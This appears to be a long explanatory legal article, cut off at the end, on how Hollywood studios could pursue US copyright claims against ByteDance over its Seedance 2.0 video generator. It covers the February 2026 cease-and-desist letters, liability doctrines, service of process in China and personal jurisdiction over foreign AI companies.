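# Enforcing US copyright claims against ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 across borders

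## Seedance 2.0, the February 2026 accusations and the steps to an enforceable claim

Seedance 2.0 is an AI video generator from ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok. It turns a written description of a scene, with optional pictures, footage or sound, into a short video with a soundtrack. ByteDance announced the model on 12 February 2026. The same day, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade association of the large Hollywood studios, accused the company of using American copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale". Cease-and-desist letters followed within days, and one was the first the MPA had sent to a major AI firm, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). On 17 August the two sides announced a memorandum of understanding, which Chen (2026) reported in *ByteDance agrees to reel in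 its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs*.

If ByteDance had refused to cooperate, the studios could have been right about the infringement and still got nothing. US copyright is a right under an American statute, and American courts enforce it, but ByteDance had its headquarters in China, and in February its authorised Seedance users were there too. An American court might have had no power over the company, or the studios might have won a judgment that no Chinese court would enforce.

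### What the model does and where people could use it

According to ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), a single request can combine a written prompt with up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. One sample prompt is for a 15-second film that combines four images: a storyboard, a character, a setting and props. Users can also edit an existing clip or have the model continue it. The model's technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), lists output of 4 to 15 seconds at 480p or 720p. On Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous videos, Seedance 2.0 ranked first for text-to-video in April 2026, 79 points ahead of Google's Veo 3.1.

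Whether a user uploads a reference or only writes a prompt matters for copyright. If a user uploads a frame from a Marvel film and asks for more of the same, the user has supplied the protected image. If the user only types "Spider-Man", the costume probably comes from the material on which ByteDance trained the model. ByteDance has not disclosed its training data, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. The launch post warns that anyone who wants to use a real person's portrait as a reference needs identity verification or prior legal authorisation, but it has no similar warning about film characters.

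A limited group of users had access to the model before the announcement. Asia Society's *China 5* dates the release to 7 February, and Trivium China's *ByteDance’s seedance 2.0 sets a new bar in AI video* (2026) describes a quiet rollout over that weekend. The technical report lists access through ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, its content-creation app Jimeng and its cloud platform Volcano Engine. Lu, in *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes viral as foreign users seek access*, reported that the test was open only in mainland China. On 16 February AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026) still described a limited test there, and so did Ortutay (2026), in *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok’s new tool is at the gates*. Screen Daily named Dreamina, the brand ByteDance uses abroad, instead of Jimeng, which looks like a mix-up given the other reports.

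People outside China could still get access. Lu describes guides to downloading the Chinese apps and a trade in ready-made accounts and usage credits, with some sellers claiming to have made more than $8,000 in two days. An American who bought such an account used Seedance in the United States, but ByteDance had not offered it there, and US courts look mainly at the defendant's own conduct. ByteDance later added the model to CapCut, the video editor it offers outside China, which makes a connection with foreign markets much easier to show.

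### The clips and the MPA's statement

The most notorious clip is 15 seconds long and shows Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt, neither of whom took part, fighting on a rooftop. Deseret News (2026) reported that Ruairi Robinson, an Oscar-nominated Irish filmmaker, said he had given Seedance only a two-line prompt. IBTimes UK's *Hollywood Panics After AI Makes Tom Cruise Fight Brad Pitt* dates the clip to 11 February, the day before the official launch, and says it drew 1.3 million views on X within 48 hours. Rhett Reese, a writer of the *Deadpool* films, responded, "It's likely over for us."

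Other clips drew on films and series directly. Deseret News lists twists on *The Lord of the Rings*, *Seinfeld*, *Titanic*, *Shrek* and *Spider-Man*, and No Film School's *MPA Calls out Seedance 2.0 for Its Unauthorized Use of Copyrighted Works* adds *Breaking Bad* spin-offs and alternative endings to *Stranger Things*. Lu mentions Iron Man fighting Ip Man, cats pummelling Godzilla, Sun Wukong facing Ultraman, and a schoolboy dunking on LeBron James. The figures in Lu's examples have little in common legally. Disney owns Iron Man, while Japanese companies outside the MPA own Godzilla and Ultraman. Sun Wukong, the Monkey King, comes from a sixteenth-century Chinese novel that anyone may adapt, and LeBron James is a real person rather than a copyrighted character.

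On 12 February, the Motion Picture Association (MPA) responded with a three-sentence statement from Charles Rivkin, its chairman and chief executive. Rivkin alleged "unauthorized use of U.S. copyrighted works on a massive scale" in a single day, faulted ByteDance for launching a service "without meaningful safeguards against infringement", and told it to stop immediately (Motion Picture Association, 2026). Safeguards are technical measures, such as filters on prompts and checks on finished videos, that stop a model from producing protected characters, scenes or likenesses. Rivkin did not name any film or character. He also did not specify whether the unlawful act was training the model, generating the clips or showing them to the public, or in which country it took place. Such omissions are normal in a press statement, but a court complaint would have to include these details.

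The MPA had taken a similar position in October 2025 against Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. Rivkin argued then that OpenAI, not rightsholders, was responsible for preventing infringement, according to TheWrap's *MPA Demands Seedance 2.0 Halt ‘Infringing Activity’ After Viral AI Video*. In its reply of 15 February, ByteDance told AFP that it respected intellectual property rights and would strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised use of intellectual property and likenesses "by users". Whether or not ByteDance meant it to, that phrase shifts responsibility away from the company, because if users are the infringers, ByteDance is at most answerable for what they did.

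The Motion Picture Association lists seven members: Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Discovery, Sony, Paramount, Netflix and Amazon's film and streaming arm. The studios own the copyrights, and under section 501(b) of the Copyright Act only the owner of an exclusive right can sue for its infringement. So the MPA can campaign and negotiate, but each studio has to sue over its own works. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax, a Shanghai developer whose video generator, Hailuo, had drawn similar complaints. ByteDance had faced no notable lawsuit by 6 March, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Seedance 2.0 sparks a backlash in the film studio industry* (2026).

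### What copyright protects, and what it leaves to the actors

Section 106 of the Copyright Act gives copyright owners exclusive rights that include reproducing the work, preparing derivative works such as adaptations and sequels, distributing copies to the public and, for films, performing the work publicly, which includes streaming it. Anyone else who does one of these things without permission infringes, unless an exception applies. AI developers usually invoke the fair use exception for training.

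A video generator can involve several of the rights on that list. Copying films into a training set is reproduction. A generated clip of Shrek may be a reproduction or a derivative work, and posting it publicly on X may be a public performance. ByteDance might copy the films, a user in Shanghai might generate the clip and a fan in Ohio might post it, so a studio has to specify which act it is suing over.

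A clip can infringe without repeating any scene from a film, because copyright can protect a character separately from the story. The leading case is *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against a man who sold replicas of the Batmobile. Cyberlaw Clinic's *DC Comics Wins Copyright Protection for Batmobile* (2015) sets out the court's test: the character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable as the same character across time, and be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression. The seller objected that the car had not always looked the same, but the court answered that James Bond and Godzilla had also changed over the years and kept their protection.

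So a video of Spider-Man in a fight that no studio filmed can still infringe. In the MiniMax case, a federal district court in California relied on *Towle* in May 2026 and found that the complaint identified dozens of characters that met the standard, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026).

The Cruise and Pitt clip does much worse under this test because it shows two actors, and an actor's face is not a character. The Copyright Act does not "protect an individual's identity in itself", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024), as quoted in Jenner & Block's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues “Digital Replica” Report Finding Urgent Need*. The actors' main protection is the right of publicity, a state-law right to control certain uses of one's identity. According to an article on Mondaq, some states have no such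 right, and several require proof that the identity has commercial value, which Cruise could easily provide. The article adds that the statutes typically do not deal with non-commercial uses, and a filmmaker's free clip on X may well be one.

A bill before Congress, the NO FAKES Act, would give every individual a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee sent it to the full Senate on 18 June 2026, as Donaldson (2026) reported for the law firm Holland & Knight. That right, too, would first belong to the person depicted. The day after the MPA's statement, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA condemned the use of its members' voices and likenesses, but a studio's copyrights do not let it sue over Cruise's face. The studio could argue that the model learned the face from its films, but that would be a claim about training, and ByteDance holds the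 evidence for it. The clip that made Seedance notorious is therefore probably among the weakest for a studio to take to court.

### Who infringes when a user types the prompt

Direct infringement means doing something reserved to the copyright owner. Secondary infringement means being liable for someone else's infringement, for example by inducing it. It is debatable whether an AI-generated clip is made by the user who wrote a two-line prompt or by the company whose model turned it into 15 seconds of film. The studios pleaded both kinds of infringement against MiniMax. They alleged that Hailuo's videos often contained costumes, accessories and background elements that the prompt didn't mention, which makes the company look more like the maker. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reported that both claims survived the motion to dismiss.

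Secondary infringement became harder to prove six weeks after the MPA's statement. In *Cox v. Sony*, a jury had awarded music companies $1 billion against an internet provider that had received notice of more than 160,000 suspected infringements by its subscribers. On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the finding of contributory liability, the main form of secondary infringement. A provider is contributorily liable only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Continuing to provide a service while knowing about the infringement is no longer enough. Weak safeguards, Rivkin's main complaint, would not seem to be enough on their own either.

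MiniMax advertised Hailuo with AI-generated images of the studios' own characters, and the court accepted that as inducement for the purposes of the motion. ByteDance's launch post contains no similar evidence. Its sample prompts ask for figure skaters, a duel in a bamboo forest and a cola advertisement, and a note says the characters used as references are either AI-generated or properly licensed. A studio suing ByteDance would have to find other marketing that shows inducement, or rely on direct infringement.

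### The steps of a US claim

A studio that starts with a clip of a character it plainly owns, such as Iron Man, must take six steps to get an order that ByteDance has to obey. Each step is harder because ByteDance is based in Beijing.

1. Serve the defendant. The studio has to deliver the complaint and summons formally. Delivery to a company in China normally goes through a Chinese government office under an international treaty, which is slower than delivery inside the United States.
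2. Establish personal jurisdiction, the court's power over this particular defendant. It depends on the company's contacts with the state where the court sits or, under Rule 4(k)(2) of the federal rules, with the whole country when no single state has jurisdiction. A developer that launches only in China creates few such contacts. In the MiniMax case an application to register the company's name as a US trademark sufficed for an initial showing.
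3. Show that US law covers the acts. This is the question of extraterritoriality. The Copyright Act generally stops at the border, and ByteDance could argue that it trained and ran the model in China.
4. Prove infringement. The studio needs to show that it owns the work and that ByteDance copied it or is liable for users who did. The training data and server logs are in ByteDance's hands, and an American order to produce them is hard to enforce in Beijing.
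5. Obtain a remedy. A court can award statutory damages, a sum within limits set by the Act for each work infringed, without proof of actual loss. It can also grant an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, with penalties for disobedience. A judge may hesitate to dictate how a service runs in China for Chinese users.
6. Make the remedy effective. If ByteDance does not pay, the studio has to find assets in the United States or ask a court elsewhere for recognition of the judgment, meaning a decision to give it effect. Chinese courts do not grant that automatically.

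If a defendant doesn't appear, the court may enter a default judgment without a trial. This spares the studio much of the fourth step but doesn't help with the sixth. MiniMax appeared and contested the case. On 22 May 2026, the court ruled that the studios had met the requirement for personal jurisdiction, at least provisionally, and that their infringement claims were plausible, but the studios still had to prove those claims.

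## The cease-and-desist letters and their legal effect

No studio is known to have taken even the first of those steps against ByteDance in February. Instead, between 13 and 20 February, five studios and then the MPA sent ByteDance six cease-and-desist letters, which are private demands to stop alleged infringement. Such a letter is not legally binding, but it puts the recipient on notice, and a court may later count that notice against a company that carries on as before.

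### Disney and Paramount write first

David Singer of Jenner & Block, Disney's outside counsel, sent Disney's letter to ByteDance's global general counsel, John Rogovin, on 13 February, the day after the launch. Axios' *Scoop*, which draws on a copy of the letter, quotes him as saying that Seedance came with "a pirated library of Disney's copyrighted characters". The examples included Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu and *Family Guy*'s Peter Griffin. Disney objected to both the training and the output. Singer accused ByteDance of reproducing and distributing the characters and making derivative works from them, all of which section 106 reserves to the copyright owner. He also called the infringement "willful", which matters for damages.

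Disney had reason to think a letter might work. It had already written to Meta, Character.AI and Google, according to TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist*. Character.AI, a chatbot company, then changed how it used Disney's characters, and Axios reported that Google removed dozens of AI-generated videos. But Disney could easily have sued these American companies at home, so their compliance is only a rough guide to what ByteDance would do.

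Paramount Skydance followed on 14 February. Gabriel Miller, its head of intellectual property, wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, according to MediaNews4U (2026). The letter also covered Seedream, ByteDance's image generator. It named *The Godfather*, *Star Trek*, *South Park*, *Avatar: The Last Airbender*, *Dora the Explorer*, *SpongeBob SquarePants* and *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles*, as TheWrap's *Paramount Insists ByteDance Stop Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Models* reported. Paramount wanted ByteDance to keep the studio's works out of training and generation and to remove infringing results from its platforms.

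Paramount called it "self-evident" that ByteDance had trained on its works. It inferred this from the output, which is reasonable because a model is unlikely to draw SpongeBob accurately without training on images of the character. But the output doesn't show whether those images came from full episodes, trailers, fan art or photographs of merchandise, or in which country ByteDance made the copies.

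### ByteDance's answer

ByteDance replied publicly on Sunday 15 February, though TheWrap dates the statement to Monday. It promised stronger safeguards and said it had "heard the concerns regarding Seedance 2.0", Ortutay reported. The company did not elaborate on the safeguards, according to a Reuters report carried in ARY News' *ByteDance pledges to prevent unauthorised IP use on AI video tool*. It also declined to say whether it had trained the model on copyrighted material, according to *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 Ignites All-Out War With Hollywood Over AI-Generated Video* (2026) on the anonymous site Intelligibberish.

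ByteDance's promise was legally sensible because it admitted nothing and committed the company to no particular filter or date. But it was close to useless to the studios, because it was too vague for them to check whether ByteDance was keeping it. US Senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch later dismissed such pledges as "a delay tactic" in a letter quoted in *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'*, from Senator Blackburn's office.

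Still, ByteDance's public promise came quickly, two days after the first letter. It's hard to say how much the letters contributed, since the actors' union had condemned Seedance on the same Friday and Japan had opened an investigation into videos of anime characters.

### Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony

On Tuesday 17 February, Wayne Smith, head of legal affairs at Warner Bros., wrote to Rogovin, a former general counsel of the studio. TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Condemns ByteDance AI Videos of DC Superheroes, ‘Game of Thrones’* quotes Smith's complaint that ByteDance was infringing "the very same properties you spent many years protecting". This was a personal dig, but it also has some legal use, because Rogovin could hardly claim not to know who owned Superman and Batman. The Decoder's *Warner Bros. says Bytedance deliberately trained Seedance on its characters* adds *Harry Potter*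 and *The Lord of the Rings* to the works at issue.

Smith rejected the suggestion that users were to blame, writing that Seedance came "pre-loaded" with the characters and that this was "a deliberate design choice by ByteDance". Like Disney and Paramount, Warner demanded safeguards. It also told ByteDance to stop training on its works, identify the datasets, block the sharing of infringing clips and deal with any licences to third parties, according to Particle.news' *Hollywood Escalates Against ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as Netflix Threatens Immediate Lawsuit*.

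Smith then used ByteDance's promise against it, asking why the guardrails had been missing at release if the company could add them so quickly. The argument is good in a letter but might fail at trial, because Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars using later fixes to prove culpable conduct. A judge may still admit them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. Smith may not have been writing for a trial, since he also wrote in the letter that the promise was a sign that the companies "may resolve this dispute business to business".

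Netflix's letter, sent the same day, was much harsher. Mindy LeMoine, Netflix's director of litigation, called Seedance a "high-speed piracy engine" and threatened "immediate litigation", which no other studio had done. The letter named *Stranger Things*, *KPop Demon Hunters*, *Squid Game* and *Bridgerton*. According to TheWrap's *Netflix Slams ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as a ‘High-Speed Piracy Engine’*, LeMoine told ByteDance to stop generating such material, remove what was already out, identify every infringement and revoke third parties' access. CinemaBlend's *Netflix And Warner Bros. Are Fighting TikTok Over AI Versions* gives the deadline as three days.

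LeMoine also argued that fair use, the defence ByteDance would most likely raise over training, does not protect copying "to create a competing commercial product", especially one that regurgitates the original. A Business Insider extract in Briefly's *Read Netflix's legal letter to ByteDance over a viral AI video tool* quotes this argument, which is Netflix's position rather than settled law.

The most useful allegation in any of the studios' letters may be the one about *Bridgerton*. LeMoine complained of videos that reproduced particular costumes, such as Sophie Baek's "Lady in Silver" gown, and alleged that ByteDance had promoted this content with #Bridgerton tags on official channels, including @BytePlusGlobal. ByteDance's launch post contains nothing that looks like inducement, but that account does if Netflix is right about the tags. A few hashtags are weaker evidence than MiniMax's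 advertisements with the studios' characters, but using them was ByteDance's own conduct, and they name a specific series.

Sony sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter on Wednesday 18 February, according to No Film School's *Sony Joins Revolt Against Seedance 2.0 Over AI Copyright Infringement*. Its general counsel, Jill Ratner, objected to outputs that "closely mimic" Sony's productions, including *Breaking Bad* and the *Spider-Verse* films. Ratner inferred from the "complete lack of observable copyright guardrails at launch" that the infringement was wilful. Sony wanted its works removed from the training data and immediate confirmation that ByteDance was adding effective guardrails. It would not tolerate "delayed or half-baked measures", according to TheWrap's *Sony Joins Hollywood’s Cease-and-Desist Barrage Against ByteDance*.

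Disney, which owns Marvel, and Sony, which makes the *Spider-Verse* films, both complained about the use of Spider-Man. Two companies can object to the same clip in letters, but in court each would have to show which exclusive right it owns.

Universal does not appear to have sent its own letter, though it had the MPA to write for it. Axios listed the studio letters on 20 February and named only Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount, Netflix and Sony, not Universal or Amazon. Universal was probably no less concerned than the other studios, since it was already suing MiniMax alongside Disney and Warner.

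### The MPA's letter of 20 February

The MPA's letter, also addressed to Rogovin, followed on Friday 20 February. Karyn Temple, the association's global general counsel, wrote it, according to AskFuzz's *ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood MPA*, which relies on the *Los Angeles Times*. Axios reported that it was the MPA's first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI firm. Four months earlier, the association had only publicly criticized OpenAI over Sora 2.

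Temple's main argument, which responds to the phrase "by users" in ByteDance's statement, is that infringement is a "feature, not a bug" of Seedance. In reasoning quoted by Davies in *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*, Temple says ByteDance trained the model on the studios' works without consent, released it without guardrails and "by its own conduct, reproduced and distributed content" that infringes. Temple describes the training as "a necessary first step" towards the infringing output.

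This is much more specific than Rivkin's statement of 12 February, which did not say what the unlawful act was. But the three accusations are not equally strong in law. Training without consent infringes unless it is fair use or falls outside the territorial reach of US copyright law. Releasing a product without guardrails does not by itself infringe any of the exclusive rights. The claim that ByteDance reproduced and distributed the clips is an allegation of direct infringement, and it depends on a court accepting that the company, rather than the user, makes the video.

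The letter came with examples, and Temple wrote that the MPA kept finding more in its "ongoing investigation". In careful wording, the letter described social media as full of videos "publicly attributed to Seedance". Anyone can label a clip as Seedance's work, so a plaintiff would need to prove that the model made it, and preferably also show who requested it and where.

The MPA responded to ByteDance's promise by writing that it needed "far more than general statements". According to Particle.news' *MPA Sets Feb. 27 Deadline as Studios Escalate Fight*, it demanded that ByteDance stop training on the studios' works, install safeguards, and confirm in writing by 27 February the specific steps it had taken. The studios could have tested ByteDance's measures against a written list, and quoted the list if the measures failed.

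The MPA called its letter a "collective industry response", according to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026). Acting collectively had some value because it showed the studios were united even while Netflix and Paramount were both trying to buy Warner Bros., and it gave ByteDance a single party to negotiate with. But the MPA could not itself sue over the films, so any threat in the letter depended on its members' willingness to go to court.

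Neither side seems to have published a reply from ByteDance by the deadline. Netflix's three-day deadline had also passed, and no notable lawsuit had followed by early March. The two sides did talk, however. When they announced their agreement in August, Rivkin referred to "constructive engagement" over the previous several months (Knapp, 2026, *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*).

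### What notice changes

A company that copies a film without permission is liable for copyright infringement even if it thought the film was free to use. Knowledge matters mainly for the remedy, because wilful infringement raises the maximum statutory damages. US courts generally treat infringement as wilful if the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the risk. If ByteDance kept generating Superman after the character's owner had written to its chief lawyer, it would struggle to claim that it did not know. ByteDance's public statement that it had "heard the concerns" also helps the studios prove knowledge.

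A cease-and-desist letter is evidence of knowledge only from the time it is received, though. ByteDance had finished training Seedance 2.0 before Singer wrote, so the February letters cannot show what it knew while it was collecting the data. Disney tried to show earlier knowledge by saying that ByteDance had acted "over Disney's well-publicized objections", and Sony by treating the missing guardrails as proof of intent. Both arguments are arguable, but neither is as strong as a dated letter.

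A letter accusing ByteDance of infringement also does not prove that ByteDance knew it was infringing. ByteDance could argue that it believed in good faith that training was fair use, or that American law did not apply to training in China. A court might well accept such a belief about training, but ByteDance would find it harder to claim a good-faith belief that anyone may sell videos of Darth Vader. Notice is also strongest for the works a letter names, and Paramount listed seven franchises from a very large catalogue.

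When the studios sent their letters, giving ByteDance notice of infringement could also help make it liable for what its users did. *Cox v. Sony*, decided five weeks after the MPA's letter, mostly ended that use of notice. A service tailored to infringement can still create such liability, and the phrase "a feature, not a bug" seems to describe one. But Seedance also generates figure skaters and cola advertisements, so tailoring would be difficult to prove. The letters remained useful against ByteDance as a direct infringer.

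In American courts, a credible threat of a lawsuit also requires the recipient to preserve relevant evidence. Netflix's letter probably triggered this duty most clearly. If ByteDance later deleted training records or generation logs, a judge with jurisdiction over the company could penalise it, for instance by telling the jury to assume that deliberately destroyed records were unfavourable to ByteDance.

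### What a letter cannot do

A cease-and-desist letter is not a court order, so ignoring one is not contempt of court. Netflix could demand a list of every infringement, and Warner could demand the names of the datasets, but ByteDance was free to refuse both. In a lawsuit, the two companies could make the same demands through formal discovery requests, which a judge could enforce.

A letter doesn't stop the limitation period either. Under section 507(b) of the Copyright Act, an owner has three years to sue after a claim arises. Only a lawsuit or a written agreement to suspend the period protects the claim while the parties negotiate. The deadline put little pressure on the studios in 2026, because claims over the first Seedance 2.0 clips would run until February 2029 and each new infringement starts its own period. Claims over the training would expire earlier, on a date the studios could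 not know without ByteDance's records, although many courts start the period only when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it.

Threatening to sue carries a small risk for the sender, because it can give the recipient grounds to sue first, in a court of its own choosing, for a declaration that it has done nothing wrong. For ByteDance, this would have meant appearing voluntarily in an American court, where the studios would otherwise have had to force it to appear.

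The great advantage of a cease-and-desist letter is that it is easy to deliver. A studio can send it by courier or email, in English, to whoever is most likely to act on it. The Hague Service Convention doesn't apply, because it covers court documents and the letter isn't one. Intelligibberish, citing unnamed experts, puts the wait for formal service in China under that treaty at up to two years.

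Rogovin, ByteDance's general counsel, or someone on Rogovin's staff probably received five of the six letters. The MPA's letter only had to reach an American address, and according to Particle.news it went to ByteDance's office in Culver City, in Los Angeles County. American law usually treats what a company's general counsel learns on the job as known to the company, and notice requires nothing more. A summons left at the same office would also raise the questions of which ByteDance company employs Rogovin and whether Rogovin can accept a lawsuit on behalf of the one in Beijing.

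## Bringing a Chinese AI company before a US court

Unlike a letter, a lawsuit requires formal service on the company and a court with personal jurisdiction over it. A studio can usually fix a problem with service given enough time and money, but a lack of jurisdiction ends the case even if the studio served the company properly.

### Serving papers in China

The United States and China both belong to the Hague Service Convention of 1965. A plaintiff must follow the treaty when American law requires sending court documents to a member country. Each member names a central authority to receive requests, and China's is the Ministry of Justice. The plaintiff's lawyers send the ministry a standard form, along with the summons and complaint and Chinese translations of both. The ministry checks the request and passes it through the Supreme People's Court to a local court, whose staff deliver the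 papers. The plaintiff's lawyers then receive a certificate as proof of service.

The translation alone is a sizeable job. The complaint against MiniMax, *Disney v. Minimax* (2025), runs to 119 pages.

Serving the complaint by mail would be much quicker, and the Convention permits it unless the receiving country objects, which China has done. A studio that sent its complaint by registered mail to ByteDance's Beijing headquarters would therefore not have served the company, even if someone signed for it. China can also refuse a request for service that it considers a threat to its sovereignty or security, although this is unusual in a commercial dispute.

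The main drawback of serving a Chinese company through the Hague Service Convention is delay. The studios suing MiniMax told the court that specialists had estimated eight to 24 months for service, according to *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit* (Levy, 2025). Under the Convention, however, a US judge may enter a default judgment without a certificate of service if the plaintiff has used a proper channel, waited at least six months and made every reasonable effort to get the certificate.

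### Ways round the Convention

The Convention applies only if the papers have to go abroad, so a plaintiff who can complete service inside the United States does not have to follow it. In *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988), the Supreme Court let a plaintiff serve Volkswagen through its American subsidiary, which Illinois law treated as the German parent's agent for receiving lawsuits. California has a similar rule. In *Yamaha Motor Co. v. Superior Court* (2009), a state appeals court let a plaintiff serve a Japanese manufacturer through the American subsidiary that sold its products in California.

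ByteDance also has American subsidiaries, and at least one plaintiff has served it at an American address. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Disney v. Minimax case marches on as Disney served Quinn Emanuel attorneys* (2026) reports that Ted Entertainment, a YouTube production company that is also suing over copyright, served ByteDance at an office in Sacramento. The address may belong to a registered agent, a firm that companies appoint to accept lawsuits for them. Either way, serving ByteDance's American company does not automatically serve its parent in Beijing. A studio relying on *Yamaha* would have to show that the American company does in California roughly what the parent would otherwise do there, and ByteDance could answer that the American company doesn't sell Seedance.

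A plaintiff can also ask the court to order another method of service abroad under Rule 4(f)(3) of the federal rules, which allows any method that no international agreement prohibits. In *Rio Properties v. Rio International Interlink* (2002), the Ninth Circuit approved service by email on a Costa Rican gambling company and held that a plaintiff need not try other methods first. American judges disagree about whether China's objection to service by mail also rules out email. An order to serve the defendant's American lawyers avoids that dispute, because the delivery takes place in the United States.

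The easiest way to meet the service requirement is for the defendant to waive formal service. A company that does so usually gets more time to respond and can still argue that the court has no jurisdiction over it. MiniMax waived service, but only after the studios had spent months trying to serve it.

### How the studios served MiniMax

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. filed their complaint in the federal court for the Central District of California on 16 September 2025. One of their lawyers was David Singer, who wrote Disney's letter to ByteDance five months later. The studios named three defendants: MiniMax, Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology (SXJT) and Nanonoble, a Singapore company. They weren't certain how the three were related, and *Disney v. Minimax* describes MiniMax as either a separate company or a subsidiary, division or trading name of SXJT. Bloomberg Government later described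 SXJT as doing business as MiniMax, which is closest to a trading name.

On 19 December, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. threatened to dismiss the case because more than 90 days had passed and the studios had filed no proof of service. He gave them until 29 December to explain and would treat silence as consent to dismissal, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld orders Disney to show cause why its case v. Minimax* (2025). The dismissal would have been without prejudice, so the studios could have refiled.

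The studios answered on Christmas Eve that the 90-day limit did not apply to defendants in China and Singapore, and argued that plaintiffs often can't control the timing of service there. Rule 4(m), which sets the limit, supports them because it expressly exempts service in a foreign country. Courts still expect a plaintiff to make an effort, and the studios said they had hired specialists in both countries.

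The case survived, and by early March 2026 the studios no longer needed to serve the defendants through the Convention. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported that lawyers from Quinn Emanuel, which represents all three defendants, had filed a joint stipulation with the studios to treat service on the firm as sufficient. Subject to the court's approval, the defendants would give up any objection to service and respond by 24 April. They filed motions to dismiss about two weeks before that date. The two sides had agreed on service less than six months after the complaint, well below the low end of the specialists' estimate.

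MiniMax may have appeared in court because it had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and investors would not have liked a default judgment in favour of Disney. Other Chinese defendants may be less willing to appear. In *Attack the Sound v. Kunlun Technologies*, another copyright case against a Chinese company, the plaintiffs had still not completed service in March.

ByteDance looks more like MiniMax here. It had American offices and staff, and a general counsel the studios already knew how to reach. It could have made a studio wait for service through China's Ministry of Justice, but it would have had difficulty avoiding service altogether.

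### What gives a court power over a foreign company

Personal jurisdiction is either general or specific. A court with general jurisdiction can hear any claim against a company, including one about events abroad. Since *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), courts normally have general jurisdiction over a company only where it is "at home", meaning where it is incorporated or has its principal place of business. ByteDance's parent is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and runs the business from Beijing, so no American court has general jurisdiction over it.

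Specific jurisdiction covers only claims connected with what the defendant did in the forum, the place where the court sits. Under the Ninth Circuit's three-part test, the defendant must have purposefully directed its activities at the forum or purposefully taken advantage of doing business there, the claim must arise out of or relate to those activities, and it must be reasonable to make the defendant appear. If the plaintiff establishes the first two parts, the defendant must present a "compelling case" that jurisdiction would be unreasonable.

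In copyright cases, courts usually apply the purposeful direction test, which requires that the defendant committed an intentional act, expressly aimed at the forum, that caused harm it knew was likely to occur there. Running a video generator is obviously intentional, and anyone who copies Disney's films can foresee where Disney will be harmed, so the argument is nearly always about express aiming.

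Courts normally consider a defendant's contacts with a single state, and a foreign company may do a little business in many states without doing enough in any of them to be sued there. Rule 4(k)(2) addresses this by counting nationwide contacts. It applies if the claim arises under federal law, no state's courts have jurisdiction over the defendant, and exercising jurisdiction is consistent with the Constitution. A studio's copyright claim meets the first requirement because copyright is federal law. In the Ninth Circuit, the studio can meet the second without analyzing all fifty states, because the court lets a plaintiff rely on the rule unless the defendant names a state where the plaintiff could have sued it. A company that wants to avoid US courts altogether has little reason to name one.

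*Will Co. v. Lee* (2022) shows that a website may need to do little specifically for Americans to count as aimed at the United States. A Japanese film producer sued the operators of ThisAV.com, a video site run from Hong Kong, for showing its films without permission. Most of the site's visitors were in Asia. But the operators hosted the site in Utah and paid for a North American content delivery network, a set of servers that keep copies of files near viewers so pages load faster. They had also posted legal notices relevant almost exclusively to people under American law. The Ninth Circuit held that they had aimed the site at the United States.

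Three years later, the same court made express aiming easier to prove. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a Californian bought sportswear on a phone, and Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the payment, installed tracking software on the device and collected the buyer's data. The Ninth Circuit heard the case *en banc*, with a larger panel that can overrule the court's earlier decisions, and rejected Shopify's defence that it treated Californians like everyone else. It held that a company can expressly aim its conduct at California without singling the state out, as long as its contact with the state is its own choice and not random or accidental. Shopify knew that the phone was in California when it took the data. The decision concerned a single state, but its reasoning applies at least as well to a nationwide test.

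Without *Briskin*, a global AI service could have used Shopify's argument, since a model usually responds to a prompt from Ohio the same way as one from Osaka. Jurisdiction now depends largely on whether the company chose to deal with users it knew were American.

*Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2025, might also help a studio, but relying on it is risky. The Court upheld a statute that subjected the PLO and the Palestinian Authority to American terrorism suits. It held that the Fifth Amendment, which limits federal power, does not impose the same minimum-contacts test as the Fourteenth, which limits the states. Rule 4(k)(2) draws on federal power, so a studio could argue that it needs to show fewer contacts than the older cases required. But the Court did not decide how far federal power extends, and the law it reviewed was narrow and reflected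 a foreign-policy judgment by Congress and the President. Congress has passed nothing similar for copyright. A studio would do better to satisfy the older test and cite *Fuld* as a fallback.

### The jurisdiction ruling in the MiniMax case

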